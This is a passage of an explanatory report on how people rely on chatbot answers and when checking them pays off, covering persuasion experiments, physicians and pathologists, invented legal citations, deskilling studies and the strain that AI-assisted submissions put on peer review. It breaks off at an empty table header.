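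With feedback, a model that had always been wrong persuaded only 21%, but one that had always been right persuaded 67%. So feedback protected people from an unreliable model but exposed them to a reliable model's occasional errors, which is a normal risk of learning whom to trust. This also suggests that feedback accounted for some of the effect in Shaw and Nave's third study, where the same people received both feedback and pay.

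People paid some attention to the content of what they read. On their first question, before the model had any track record, 84% of those who disagreed with it switched when it argued for the truth, compared with 57% when it argued for a falsehood. Jones and colleagues found no such difference on the questions people were least sure about, where they probably knew too little to spot a false argument.

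In the first experiment, participants who used the consistently wrong model realised that it was often wrong, but not why. On seven-point scales, they rated honest error (5.7) and deliberate deception (5.9) about equally likely, though the researchers had told the model to mislead them.

### Doctors and pathologists

Professionals in their own field have more at stake and more knowledge to draw on. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports an experiment with 46 physicians whose accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with a language model's help. The physicians switched answers 64.3% of the time when they were wrong and the model was right, but kept their own answer only 64.6% of the time when they were right and the model was wrong. The break-even argument therefore holds outside puzzles, since the physicians became more accurate overall despite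 giving up some right answers.

The physicians accepted advice more often when it came with a supporting citation, whether the advice was right or wrong. They adopted 77% of correct recommendations that had a citation, compared with 34% of those that didn't. But they resisted only 35% of wrong recommendations that had one, compared with 92% of those that didn't. The advice with citations was not the same advice as the advice without them, so the citations may not explain the whole difference.

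Some studies of pathologists who used specialised image-reading systems, rather than chatbots, report much lower rates of harm. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether a tissue measurement was above or below a 25% threshold, then saw an AI's estimate. Wrong advice overturned a correct judgment in 38 of 560 assessments, about 7%. Time pressure did not change that rate, but it made the resulting errors larger. Correct advice fixed a wrong judgment in 29 assessments, so the AI caused slightly more errors than it corrected.

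The 7% can't be compared directly with Shaw and Nave's 79.8%, because it is a share of all assessments, including those where the AI was right or the expert was already wrong. The 79.8% is a share of only the cases where people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong. The experts also recorded their own estimate first, which gave them an answer to defend.

Such figures depend heavily on how often the AI errs. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that the AI's wrong output led pathologists into error in only 0.2% of observations, and that improvements outnumbered losses. The rate could be low because the pathologists were careful, or because the system seldom gave them a wrong answer to adopt.

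### Surrender, advice-taking and automation bias

Shaw and Nave distinguish cognitive surrender from cognitive offloading, in which a person hands a limited task to a tool but stays in charge of the reasoning, as when using a calculator for arithmetic. They estimated how common each was from all the cases in their three studies where someone consulted the chatbot and it was wrong. In 73.2% of these cases the person adopted the chatbot's answer, which Shaw and Nave classed as surrender. In 19.7% the person overruled it and got the puzzle right, which they classed as offloading. In the other 7.1% the person overruled it but still got the puzzle wrong.

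This classification uses only the answers people submitted, although surrender is defined by how they reached them. The figures therefore measure how often people submitted the same wrong answer as the chatbot, but not how much they thought about it. Someone who worked through the chatbot's explanation and found it convincing would count as surrendering, and so would someone who had already thought of the same wrong answer. Overruling a chatbot is also an odd test of offloading, since a person who overrules it hasn't handed the task over.

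Psychologists have long studied similar mistakes under the name automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as a tendency to rely too much on automated output while discounting information that contradicts it. In aviation, people have overlooked problems that an automated system failed to flag, and have acted on its bad advice. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) describes a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey that attributed such errors to how people divide their attention.

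Shaw and Nave argue that surrender is broader because the person stops deliberating altogether instead of making a particular kind of error. That may be true, but their experiments measured one such error, acting on bad advice. The technology is a clearer difference, since a chatbot gives fluent reasons and will advise on almost anything, whereas a cockpit warning comes without an explanation.

Those reasons seem to matter. In Jones and colleagues' third experiment, some participants saw only a message, labelled as coming from an AI assistant, stating which answer was correct. The message persuaded 17% of them on the last question, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation. If people were only deferring to AI, the bare answer should have worked nearly as well.

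The participants in these experiments also took more advice than people usually do. Marcoccia and colleagues cite a review which found that people typically move only about a third of the way from their own estimate towards an adviser's. But people in those studies usually start with an estimate of their own, whereas the participants here had no initial answer to many of the film questions.

Jones and colleagues compared human and AI advisers in their fourth experiment. Participants ended up with the adviser's answer in 83% of discussions with the language model and 65% of discussions with a human. The human advisers were other participants, who often had to argue for answers they didn't believe, and their messages were about a quarter as long as the model's. The result shows that a language model can be more persuasive than a stranger with no special knowledge, but comparing it with a doctor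 or a physics teacher would be a harder test.

Some people make the opposite mistake and reject good advice. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) asked people to make a series of personal finance decisions with AI advice that was always appropriate, and never told them whether they or the AI had been right. Participants who considered themselves experts accepted less of the advice as the experiment went on. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute this to the effort of repeatedly weighing the advice against their own judgment.

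Researchers have begun to use "surrender" to explain behaviour outside the laboratory. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) links generative AI to shorter study times on mathematics problems and weaker retention, and treats the pattern as surrender across a population of students. It notes that calculators and search engines saved time without the same loss of knowledge. But a student who knowingly copies an answer to finish the homework may learn just as little without believing that they solved the problem or even that the answer is right.

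## Why answers go unchecked

Few of the experiments on wrong answers gave participants another source to consult. People using a chatbot at home or at work can usually open a cited page, search for a second source or ask someone who knows. These checks take time, and most answers are right, so skipping them is often sensible.

### When a check is worth its cost

Suppose an answer is wrong with probability p, a check finds the error with probability d, and finding it avoids a loss of L minutes. Someone who skips the check loses p × L minutes on average. Someone who checks spends C minutes and still loses p × (1 − d) × L on average, because the check misses some errors. Checking is therefore worthwhile when:

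C < p × d × L

An analyst might ask a chatbot for a sales figure to put in a report. Checking the figure takes ten minutes and has an 80% chance of catching an error if there is one, while an error left in the report would take 300 minutes to fix. If the chatbot gets 2% of such figures wrong, checking saves an average of 0.02 × 0.8 × 300 = 4.8 minutes of rework, less than the ten it takes. At a 10% error rate, it saves 24 minutes. Checking breaks even at an error rate of about 4.2%.

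A large enough potential loss justifies checking even a very reliable source. If a wrong answer about ibuprofen would put the man with back pain in hospital for a week, he stands to lose about 10,000 minutes. Calling a pharmacist who catches nine errors in ten is then worth up to nine minutes of his time, even if the chatbot is wrong only once in 1,000 answers.

People can also choose how long to check. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, treats checking as a search in which each further minute is less likely to turn up an error than the one before. In his example, it takes five minutes on average to find an error that is there. Fixing it costs ten minutes, and missing it costs 600. Another minute of checking is worthwhile as long as:

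(chance that an undiscovered error remains ÷ 5) × (600 − 10) > 1

A careful worker therefore stops when that chance has fallen to 5 ÷ 590, or about 0.85%. Checking takes about 12 minutes if the error rate starts at 10%, and about four if it starts at 2%. Either way, about 0.85% of the finished work contains an error. In this model, a better chatbot makes the work faster but no more accurate, until its error rate drops below 0.85% and the worker stops checking. The exact result depends on the assumed pattern of search, and Lijo did not test it on people.

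The worker also has to know the error rate. If the true rate is 10% and the worker believes it is 1%, they save about 12 minutes per task but lose 33.5 minutes overall once the missed errors are counted. Overestimating the rate tenfold loses them only about seven minutes. Learning the rate from experience is slow. To be 95% confident that a chatbot's error rate is below 0.85%, someone would have to check 352 answers of the same kind and find no errors.

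Lijo tested how giving an AI reviewer the wrong error rate affected its checks of financial briefs against company filings. When 30% of the briefs contained a wrong figure and the reviewer was told so, it let none through. When he told it the rate was 3%, wrong figures got through in 22.5% of the briefs. The reviewer corrected every error it looked up and missed only those it hadn't checked.

### How sensible choices let errors through

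An office that uses 1,000 chatbot figures, 2% of them wrong, will put 20 wrong figures into its reports if nobody checks. By the analyst's numbers, checking them all would take 10,000 minutes and avoid 4,800 minutes of rework, so the office is right not to check, even though the errors get published.

The decision gets worse when other people have to fix the mistake. Suppose the chatbot is wrong 10% of the time, and the analyst would do only 30 of the 300 minutes of rework, leaving the rest to colleagues. On average, the check saves the office 24 minutes of rework but saves the analyst only 2.4. An analyst who considers only their own time will skip it, and the office will lose a net 14 minutes on average.

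When many people use the same answer, each has little reason to check it. If 100 readers would each lose ten minutes to a wrong figure, and 2% of figures are wrong, checking a figure would save the group an average of 20 minutes but any one reader only 12 seconds. Each may also assume that somebody else has already checked.

In Shaw and Nave's third study, people rejected more wrong answers when they were paid and given immediate feedback, but everyday users seldom have either incentive or feedback. They immediately notice the time they save, but may never learn that an answer was wrong.

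### Rare errors are easier to miss

Under the checking rule, the chance of finding an error is fixed, but people miss a larger share of things that rarely appear. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools among other objects, a task similar to screening airport luggage for weapons. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

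People who rarely find anything stop looking sooner and want stronger evidence before they report a find. Both habits probably contribute to answers going unchecked. Experts are affected too. In a 2013 study by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, radiologists missed 30% of the cancers that the researchers had added to their normal workload, where cancer is rare, compared with 12% in a test set where half the cases showed cancer.

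Better models could therefore make the remaining errors harder to catch, even if the obvious errors didn't tend to disappear first. But fewer errors would still get through overall. If chatbot users missed errors at the same rates as Wolfe's participants, a tenfold fall in the chatbot's error rate, from 10% to 1%, would cut the share of answers with an undetected error about fivefold, from 1.6% to 0.3%.

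These experiments used images, and the effect may differ for prose. It should matter most to people who rely on noticing when something in an answer looks wrong. People who look up every claim in another source rely on this less, but they may also get careless after many claims turn out to be correct.

### What people do with the answers

The largest body of evidence comes from chat logs. For its *AI Fluency Index*, Anthropic (2026) analysed 9,830 conversations of several exchanges each with its chatbot Claude, all from one week in January 2026. Another Claude model classified whether the user had done any of 11 things, such as setting a goal or checking a fact. In 1,209 of the conversations, Claude produced an "artifact", such as a document, code or a tool.

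When Claude was making something, users were 14.7 percentage points more likely to clarify their goal and 14.5 points more likely to specify a format. But they were 3.7 points less likely to check facts, 5.2 points less likely to point out missing context, and 3.1 points less likely to question Claude's reasoning.

One explanation is that users see less need to check work that looks finished. Anthropic also suggests that facts may matter less in some of these tasks, such as designing a web page, and that users may check the result somewhere else, for example by running the code. The logs cover only what people typed to Claude, so they can't show which explanation is right.

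Scientists seem to follow up more when they have more reason to. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), all affiliated with OpenAI, studied over half a million scientific messages that 1,819 academics sent to ChatGPT. The scientists asked for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of their requests. Within the same kind of task, they did so more often when the request called for greater expertise. This fits the checking rule if answers to those requests are more likely to be wrong.

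Few people open the sources an AI cites. Pew Research Center recorded the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025 and found that people who saw an AI summary on Google clicked a link inside it on 1% of visits. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of visits with a summary and 15% of visits without one. Participants in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues rarely opened the chatbot's links either, but many searched for the answer separately, so a low click rate is weak evidence that people check nothing. Many searches are also for things like the date of a football match, where a wrong answer does little harm.

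When people do check, they often use the method that takes the least effort. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) reports what scientists said they did with AI-written code: 52.8% ran it to see whether it worked, 22.5% inspected the output, 19.4% read the code, and only 7.5% compared the result with a known one. Running a program exposes a missing bracket at once, but a program that averages the wrong column will still run. In terms of the checking rule, running the code takes little effort but is unlikely to find the errors that matter most to a scientist.

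Liu and colleagues planted errors in a chatbot's answers, logged every click, and gave participants tasks that called for different kinds of checking. Participants could judge a ranking of survival items by common sense, compare a summary with the original article, and look up travel details online. Those who let few errors through worked more independently once they had verified an answer, and edited text after pasting it, while those who let many through kept returning to the chatbot's answer.

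Liu and colleagues hope that software could use these patterns to spot overreliance as it happens. That would need care, because copying a whole paragraph is sensible when the answer is correct. Participants also needed the chatbot's help to finish within the time limit, so some of the copying may have been due to time pressure.

### How much time checking takes

Some of the time that AI saves goes into checking what it produces. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed over 600 scientists for *AI in Science*, and the scientists reported saving nearly seven hours a week. According to Achim's *The Verification Bottleneck* (2026), which cites the same survey, 46% of those who reported saving time spent more than a quarter of it checking AI output. For someone who saves seven hours, that is more than an hour and three-quarters.

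Office workers report a heavier burden. The Miami Herald's *AI is cutting hours of office work* describes a survey in which AI users said they saved about 11 hours a week but spent more than six on "botsitting". This isn't comparable with the scientists' figure, because botsitting includes correcting mistakes and rerunning prompts as well as checking.

Both surveys rely on people's own estimates, which can be far off. Lijo notes that in a study by the research group METR, software developers' estimates of how much AI had changed their speed were off by about 40 percentage points. The figures still suggest that many people spend a good deal of time checking, even if they open few links, but they don't show whether that time goes to the answers that most need it.

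### Invented cases in court

Court filings give unusually clear evidence of unchecked answers, because a judge can establish that a cited case doesn't exist. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a database of rulings in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. With a few exceptions, he leaves out cases where one side merely accused the other, and he can't include inventions that no court noticed.

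The number of cases grew quickly. Langham (2026), writing for the Maryland State Bar Association, gives the database's US totals as 11 for 2023, 37 for 2024, 524 for 2025, and 668 for 2026 up to late July. Robert (2026) reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* that Charlotin had found 2,334 cases worldwide by 23 November 2026.

The growth may have stopped. Charlotin counted 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third, and 117 in the fourth by the time of Robert's article. He attributes the decline largely to better models and tools, and he considers the total small. We can't calculate an error rate from these counts without knowing how many filings people prepared with AI. An increase in cases could also mean that judges had become quicker to notice them.

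The recent fall is less certain because some cases are added late. The quarterly counts for 2026 add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from earlier years. But in the last days of 2025, Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at 712. Charlotin must have found more than 200 of the older cases after that, so the counts for the latest quarters will probably grow too.

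Lawyers seem to have good reason to check citations. Suppose a lawyer charges $200 an hour, looking up a case takes two minutes, and citing an invented one brings a $1,000 fine, equal to five hours' work. Checking is worthwhile if more than one citation in 150 is invented, even before counting damage to the lawyer's reputation. A lawyer who doesn't check probably believes that invented cases are rarer than that, or that nobody will notice.

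Lawyers who use specialised research software may feel especially safe. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues, which found that these tools gave false information 17% to 33% of the time, even though they retrieve real documents before answering. Those tests predate current models, but in April 2026 courts were still penalising lawyers for inventions that Charlotin traces to legal products from LexisNexis and a rival, CoCounsel. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, notes that the problem has continued despite court orders, ethics opinions and training courses.

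Many of those responsible aren't lawyers. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, Lee (2026) provisionally attributes 64 of his 100 entries to people representing themselves and 18 to lawyers; the rest are mixed or unclear. His count includes suspected as well as confirmed cases. A person without legal training may not know how to look up a case or tell whether it supports their argument, so checking takes them more effort and finds less. They also risk less. For most of the self-represented litigants in Charlotin's entries from late April 2026, the database lists either a warning or no penalty.

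When users don't check an answer, the work falls to other people. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* warns that opposing lawyers and the court can spend countless hours on unconfirmed AI results. A judge quoted by Bloomberg Government said that courts have few resources for finding false citations. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* describes a case in which a court ordered an attorney to pay more than $55,000 for the time opposing counsel had spent on AI fabrications.

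At $200 an hour, $55,000 is 275 hours. If an invented citation typically did that much harm, a two-minute check would be worthwhile, counting everyone's time, even if only one citation in 8,000 were invented. This case was unusually expensive, but the difference between one in 150 and one in 8,000 shows how much the value of checking depends on whose time is counted. Making the attorney pay shifts the cost back to the person who could have prevented it with the least effort.

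Several people read a court filing, but they don't always catch a made-up case. In May 2026, Georgia's highest court vacated a trial court's order that contained invented and misrepresented cases, and Charlotin lists both the prosecutor and the judge as responsible. In Quebec, a court annulled an arbitrator's award for the same reason.

A user may get a fictitious case from an AI without having asked for one. Rose (2026), in *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court*, reported that prosecutors in England had cited a non-existent case for at least the second time. The High Court called this "unsatisfactory" but found that it made no difference to the outcome. EconoTimes' *UK High Court Dismisses Challenge After CPS Record Cites Nonexistent Case* (2026) adds that the challenge concerned the prosecution of a child and that, according to the Guardian, an AI search summary may have supplied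 the reference.

Invented cases are also the easiest kind of error to find, because looking up the case name exposes them in a minute or two. In February 2026, a US federal appeals court observed that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or false statements of law (Calvert, 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*). To catch a false quotation, someone has to search the judgment, and to catch a misstated rule, they have to read and understand it. So a fall in invented cases could coincide with a rise in errors that take longer to find, and fewer of those would reach the database.

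### Whether reliance weakens the ability to check

If long use of AI makes people worse at recognising errors, they will find fewer when they check, and so have less reason to check. No study described here directly tested whether regular users get worse at catching a chatbot's mistakes, but several measured closely related skills.

The best-known evidence comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The centres had introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on screen during a colonoscopy, and the doctors used it for some patients but not others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with those done without it in the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma,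 a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after.

A doctor who finds fewer growths unaided would presumably also notice fewer of those that the AI misses. But the study was observational, and other things changed at the same time. The total number of examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more tired or hurried. Each had already performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so losing that much skill in three months would be surprising. They may instead have got used to waiting for the system's markers, which may be easier to reverse than a loss of skill. The system also recognises images, so the result may not carry over to reading a chatbot's prose.

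Bastani and colleagues (2025) studied high-school students who were still learning mathematics, and found that those who practised with an unrestricted chatbot did worse in an exam afterwards. These students failed to gain a skill, whereas the doctors may have lost one. Failing to gain a skill could be the more serious problem for checking answers, because a person who never learned algebra can't recover it by not using the chatbot for a month. The experiment covered only a few practice sessions at one school in Turkey, with a model from 2023, so it can't show what years of use would do.

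Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, came closer to measuring the skills needed for checking. They had 52 programmers, most of them early in their careers, complete tasks with a software library that was new to them. Half could use an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, without AI, those who had used the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%. The difference was largest on questions about debugging (finding and correcting errors in code). The assistant didn't make people reliably faster at the tasks.

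Programmers who had the assistant write the code scored below 40% on the quiz, while those who asked it for explanations, or who asked it conceptual questions and wrote the code themselves, scored 65% or more. These subgroups were small, and people chose how to work, so the more capable programmers may have asked better questions. The quiz also came straight after the tasks, so it measured what people learned in about an hour. They might have learned more later if the code broke and they had to repair it.

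In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, students with AI learned more on average, but the few who had it do their work soon lost their advantage. Both experiments suggest that people learn less when the AI does the part of a task they would otherwise have to work out themselves. A junior programmer who hands all the debugging to an AI may save time on every task but still be unable to tell a year later whether the AI's code is right.

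## When producing papers becomes cheaper than reviewing them

Before a journal publishes a paper, its editor usually asks a few other experts to check it, generally without pay. This check, called peer review, spares most readers from checking the paper themselves. Language models can now help authors write, code and analyse data much faster. If reviewing doesn't speed up as much, journals receive more papers than experts can properly check.

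### How effort can reveal quality

Editors can't examine every submission closely, so they look for quick signs of quality, such as careful writing and thorough analysis. The economist Michael Spence showed in 1973 why such signs can work. A sign reveals quality if producing it takes more effort or money for less capable people.

Suppose an editor accepts only polished papers, and an author will spend up to 10 days polishing a paper to get it accepted. Polishing takes 4 days for an author with strong results and 12 for one with weak results, who has to work around gaps in the evidence. Only the author with strong results will polish, so the editor can tell the papers apart without checking the results.

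If AI cuts these costs to 1 and 3, the strong author gains 9 and the weak author gains 7, so both polish. The editor can separate them again by demanding more work, such as extra analyses and longer appendices. If costs rise in proportion to the work, the weak author gives up only when the editor demands k times as much and:

3 × k > 10

k > 3.33

The strong author then spends slightly more than 3.33, still less than the original 4. But reviewers have to read more than three times as much.

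The example assumes that AI helps both authors equally, so the weak author's costs remain three times as high as the other's. If AI cut the weak author's cost to 1.5, the editor would have to demand 6.7 times as much work. If both authors' costs were the same, the editor could not use polish to tell them apart.

Polish was never a fair test, though. A scientist with strong results but poor English might also have faced a cost of 12, and the editor would have lost a good paper. When writing well takes less effort, editors receive some of these good papers along with the weak ones.

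### What happened when writing became cheap

In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted online without waiting for peer review. The preprints were posted to the repositories arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN from January 2018 to June 2024.

To detect AI-assisted writing, the researchers measured how often words appeared in abstracts from before 2023, then had GPT-3.5 rewrite those abstracts and measured again. They flagged later abstracts whose wording resembled the rewritten versions. They treated an author's first flagged paper as the start of AI use and compared the author's output before and after that point with the output of similar authors who had no flagged papers.

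Output rose by 36.2% on arXiv, 52.9% on bioRxiv and 59.8% on SSRN. Gains by group ranged from 23.7%, among arXiv authors with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries, to 89.3%, among bioRxiv authors with Asian names at Asian institutions. Names are a rough guide to first language, but the pattern suggests that the difficulty of writing in English had been limiting many scientists' output.

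The researchers also tested whether complex writing, with long sentences and long words, was still a sign of good research. They judged quality by whether a preprint had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. Papers with more complex writing were more likely to be published if they showed no signs of AI, but less likely if they were AI-assisted. The same reversal appeared in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference.

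Kusumegi and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI caused the rise in output. Researchers entering a productive period write more papers, which gives the detector more chances to flag one, so the apparent start of AI use may partly reflect productivity. The detector was also applied only to abstracts and probably missed text that authors had edited heavily. This could affect the reversal too, because the most complex AI-assisted abstracts may be the ones edited least, and their complexity would then partly reflect carelessness. Preprints posted in spring 2024 had little time to be published by June, when the study stopped counting publications.

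Even if carelessness explains part of the reversal, editors can no longer take sophisticated prose as a sign of a good paper. Kusumegi and colleagues warn that editors may rely more on an author's reputation and institution, which would hurt some of the researchers AI has helped most.

Evidence from hiring shows more directly what happens when a signal becomes easier to produce. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers bid for tasks with a short written proposal. They used a language model to score how well each proposal was tailored to the job, and click records to measure how long the worker had spent on the proposal.

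Before language models became common, tailoring a proposal one standard deviation better to the job improved a worker's chance of being hired as much as lowering the bid by $26, on bids that ranged from $30 to $250. Tailoring also predicted whether the worker would complete the job. After language models became common, employers valued tailoring much less, and it no longer predicted completion. Among proposals that workers wrote with the site's own AI tool, the better-tailored ones tended to take less effort.

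Galdin and Silbert then simulated the earlier market without written proposals. Employers hired workers in the top fifth by ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Average wages fell by 5%. The total economic benefit fell by only 1%, partly because workers no longer spent time writing and the less able workers tended to have lower costs. This simulation treats proposals as completely uninformative, so it doesn't measure how much hiring has actually changed.

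*Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025) also reports that AI weakened cover letters as a signal on Freelancer.com, and suggests that the loss could be worse in markets where employers have fewer other credible signals. Journal editors can get other information from reviewers, but only if enough are available.

### More submissions and harder-to-find reviewers

Journals and preprint servers received many more papers in 2025 than in 2024. Elsevier's total comes from its own *Advancing human progress together*, and MDPI's figures come from its own *Scaling Open Access with Integrity* (2026). Achim compiled the rest from annual reports.

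| | Submissions in 2025 | Growth since 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Elsevier | 4.2 million | about 20% |
| Springer Nature | 3.1 million | more than 30% |
| MDPI | 669,000 | 12% |
| arXiv | 284,486 | 14.3% |

Growth in submissions may have sped up since. Dahl (2026) reported in *Is Growth Always Good News?* that journals using ScholarOne, the submission system Dahl manages, received 33% more papers in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. The previous year's growth was 17%.

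Submissions can grow faster than the number of papers, because authors often send a rejected paper to another journal. If journals go from accepting one submission in four to one in five, an author who keeps trying needs five attempts on average instead of four, so submissions rise by 25% for the same number of papers. Elsevier published 795,000 articles in 2025, fewer than one for every five submissions.

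Dahl found that submissions grew fastest, by 81%, at journals that had received fewer than 15 a quarter in 2025, compared with 20% at those that had received more than 1,500. People who write hasty AI-assisted papers may be targeting journals with little capacity to screen them, but Dahl notes that legitimate growth could produce the same pattern. Chance probably contributes too, since some journals with very few submissions in one year were having an unusually quiet year.

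Editors are rejecting more papers without sending them to reviewers, a practice known as desk rejection. Between 2022 and 2025, desk rejections on ScholarOne grew by 72%, while all decisions grew by 43%. The number of desk rejections per acceptance rose from 1.69 to 2.49. This saves reviewers' time but takes more of the editors' time, and it makes quick signs of quality more important.

Reviewers have also become harder to recruit. *New Report Highlights Trends and Challenges in Peer Review* (NISO, 2026) summarises eight years of data from Silverchair's ScholarOne system. Reviewers accepted 43% of invitations in 2018 but only 22% in 2024. The total amount of reviewing stayed roughly steady because the number of invitations more than doubled. At the 2018 rate, 100 invitations produce 43 acceptances, and at the 2024 rate, 200 produce 44. Since the pool of reviewers grew by 54%, the average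 reviewer seems to have accepted about a third fewer reviews.

Reviewers were becoming harder to recruit long before chatbots. *Recruitment of reviewers is becoming harder at some journals* documents this at six ecology and evolution journals, where, according to Achim, the share of invitations that led to a completed review fell from about 56% in 2003 to 37% in 2015. AI may be making the shortage worse.

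Reviewers are hard to find partly because editors often ask the wrong people. In Silverchair's data, invitations were most likely to succeed when editors already had a relationship with the reviewer. *Future of Peer Review Report 2025* (Silverchair, 2025) shows that reviewers' output grew by 60% to 93% between 2018 and 2024 in South, Southeast and East Asia and North Africa, while it fell slightly in North America and Western Europe. Journals could probably find more reviewers by looking beyond their usual networks, but even then reviewers would struggle to keep up with submissions growing by 20% or 30% a year.

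### How verified knowledge could fall

If authors simply wrote papers faster than reviewers could check them, the amount of verified research might stop growing, but it wouldn't have to fall. Achim's model of peer review, from October 2026, shows how it could fall even if the number of researchers stayed the same. It has three kinds of participant:

- Researchers know how good their work is and choose the scope of their paper, meaning how extensive and ambitious it is.
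- An editor sees a paper's scope but not its quality, and decides how deeply reviewers should examine papers of each scope.
- Reviewers decide how much time to give, based on how much an average hour of reviewing contributes to science.

Achim measures that contribution as "verified value", the scientific value that review can be expected to establish. It increases with the quality and scope of the research and the depth of the review. Researchers try to maximize the verified value of their own paper minus the cost of producing it, while the editor tries to maximize total verified value.

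An hour of reviewing establishes more when the research is strong, so the editor would like to direct more review time to strong papers. But because researchers benefit from deeper review, a weak researcher may produce a broader paper to get the treatment meant for a strong one. The editor can prevent this only if:

extra verified value from imitating a strong researcher ≤ extra cost of producing the broader paper

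When papers take less work to produce, the right-hand side shrinks. The editor can demand even broader papers from strong researchers, as in the polishing example, but these take longer to review. Achim proves that preserving any fixed difference in verified value this way eventually takes more reviewer time than any finite budget allows. The editor can instead make imitation less rewarding by giving strong papers less scrutiny than they merit and weak papers more.

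Past some level of technology, the editor therefore gets no more verified knowledge from the same reviewer time, and may get less, even with the best possible policy. Reviewers then see that their time achieves less and offer less of it, which reduces verified knowledge again. In a version where the cost of reviewing rises with the square of the time supplied, and the equilibrium is stable, the total loss is:

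loss with reviewer time fixed × 2 ÷ (2 − ε)

Here ε is the percentage by which verified knowledge rises when reviewer time rises by 1%. If ε is 0.5, a 3% loss becomes a 4% loss once reviewers cut back.

The result reverses if the editor can observe quality directly. Nobody can then gain by imitating a stronger researcher, and more worthwhile projects become feasible when papers take less work to produce. Verified knowledge and the time reviewers offer rise or stay level. Real editors fall between the two cases because they can judge some of a paper's quality before sending it out. In the model, better early information about quality, or faster ways of checking it, would increase both verified knowledge and the time reviewers offer.

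Achim doesn't show that science has passed the point where the decline begins, or estimate where that point is. The decline can level off if the editor ends up treating all researchers alike. It continues only if better researchers' work is especially efficient to review when it has broad scope and gets relatively little scrutiny.

The model also assumes that AI makes papers cheaper to produce without making them quicker to review, and that reviewers care only about their average scientific impact. If real reviewers also act from duty or loyalty, as Silverchair's finding about relationships suggests some do, the model overstates how much they would cut back on reviewing. Even if verified knowledge falls, society saves some of the cost of producing research, so overall welfare could rise or fall.

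### Other explanations of the bottleneck

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, compare the cost of automating tasks across the economy with the cost of having people verify the results. They argue that computing power keeps lowering the cost of automation, while human time and experience limit how far the cost of verification can fall. The gap is widest for tasks that AI can do cheaply but that are too expensive for people to check. A company may still profit from using unchecked output for these tasks if other people bear much of the cost of the errors.

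They also expect expertise to shrink. Junior workers learn to judge work partly by doing routine tasks, so automating those tasks eventually leaves fewer expert checkers. Shen and Tamkin's short experiment with programmers gives some support to the first step of this argument.

Catalini and colleagues argue that the amount people can verify limits how much value the economy gets from AI's growing output. Achim presents the peer-review model as a formal version of that argument for science, but the model adds a reason why the limit itself could fall. When papers become easier to produce, editors lose information they had used to decide where to spend reviewers' time.

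You, Cao and Gurevych (2026), in *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI*, focus on volume. They define verification pressure as:

Λ = claims arriving × cost of checking each claim ÷ checking capacity

If Λ is 1 or less, reviewers can check everything. If it is 2, they can check half the claims and judge the rest by signs such as benchmark scores and presentation. With q as the share checked, and r as the variance of the errors in those quick judgments divided by the variance in papers' true value, the correlation between reviewers' scores and true value is:

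ρ = 1 ÷ √(1 + (1 − q)² × r)

If r is 1, doubling the pressure from 2 to 4 lowers the correlation from 0.89 to 0.80. These figures are too high for the situation You and colleagues describe, in which reviewers either check a paper or don't, because their formula gives every paper a blend of the two kinds of score. If each paper gets one or the other, (1 − q) should not be squared, and the correlation still falls, but from 0.82 to 0.76.

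You and colleagues also model how authors divide their effort between sound research and looking good. Authors stop putting effort into soundness altogether when:

(1 − q) × return on looking good ≥ return on the first bit of sound research

Suppose the return on sound research starts at 1, and making a paper look good returns 1.5 when nobody checks it. At a pressure of 2, looking good returns 0.75 on average, so authors still do some sound research. At a pressure of 4, it returns 1.125 and they do none. A journal's scores could therefore still look fairly reliable after its authors have lost the incentive to do sound research. This version leaves out professional pride and the risk that someone exposes an error later, both of which would keep some authors honest.

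### Whether AI can do the checking

All these models predict less trouble if AI also makes checking easier. It already has in parts of mathematics, where computers can check proofs written in a formal language, but most papers contain claims that nobody has written in that form. Silverchair reports that 53% of reviewers use AI for reviewing tasks anyway, mostly without guidance from publishers.

*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) tested AI reviewers by planting 100 errors in ten open-access psychology papers. The first errors were too easy to catch, so Litvak made them subtler. Some changed what a paper said, while others removed information readers would need, such as how the researchers had calculated their main measure. The reviewers included ordinary chatbot models and two commercial reviewing tools, Refine.ink and Reviewer3.

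| System | Errors caught | Comments on the ten papers | Cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
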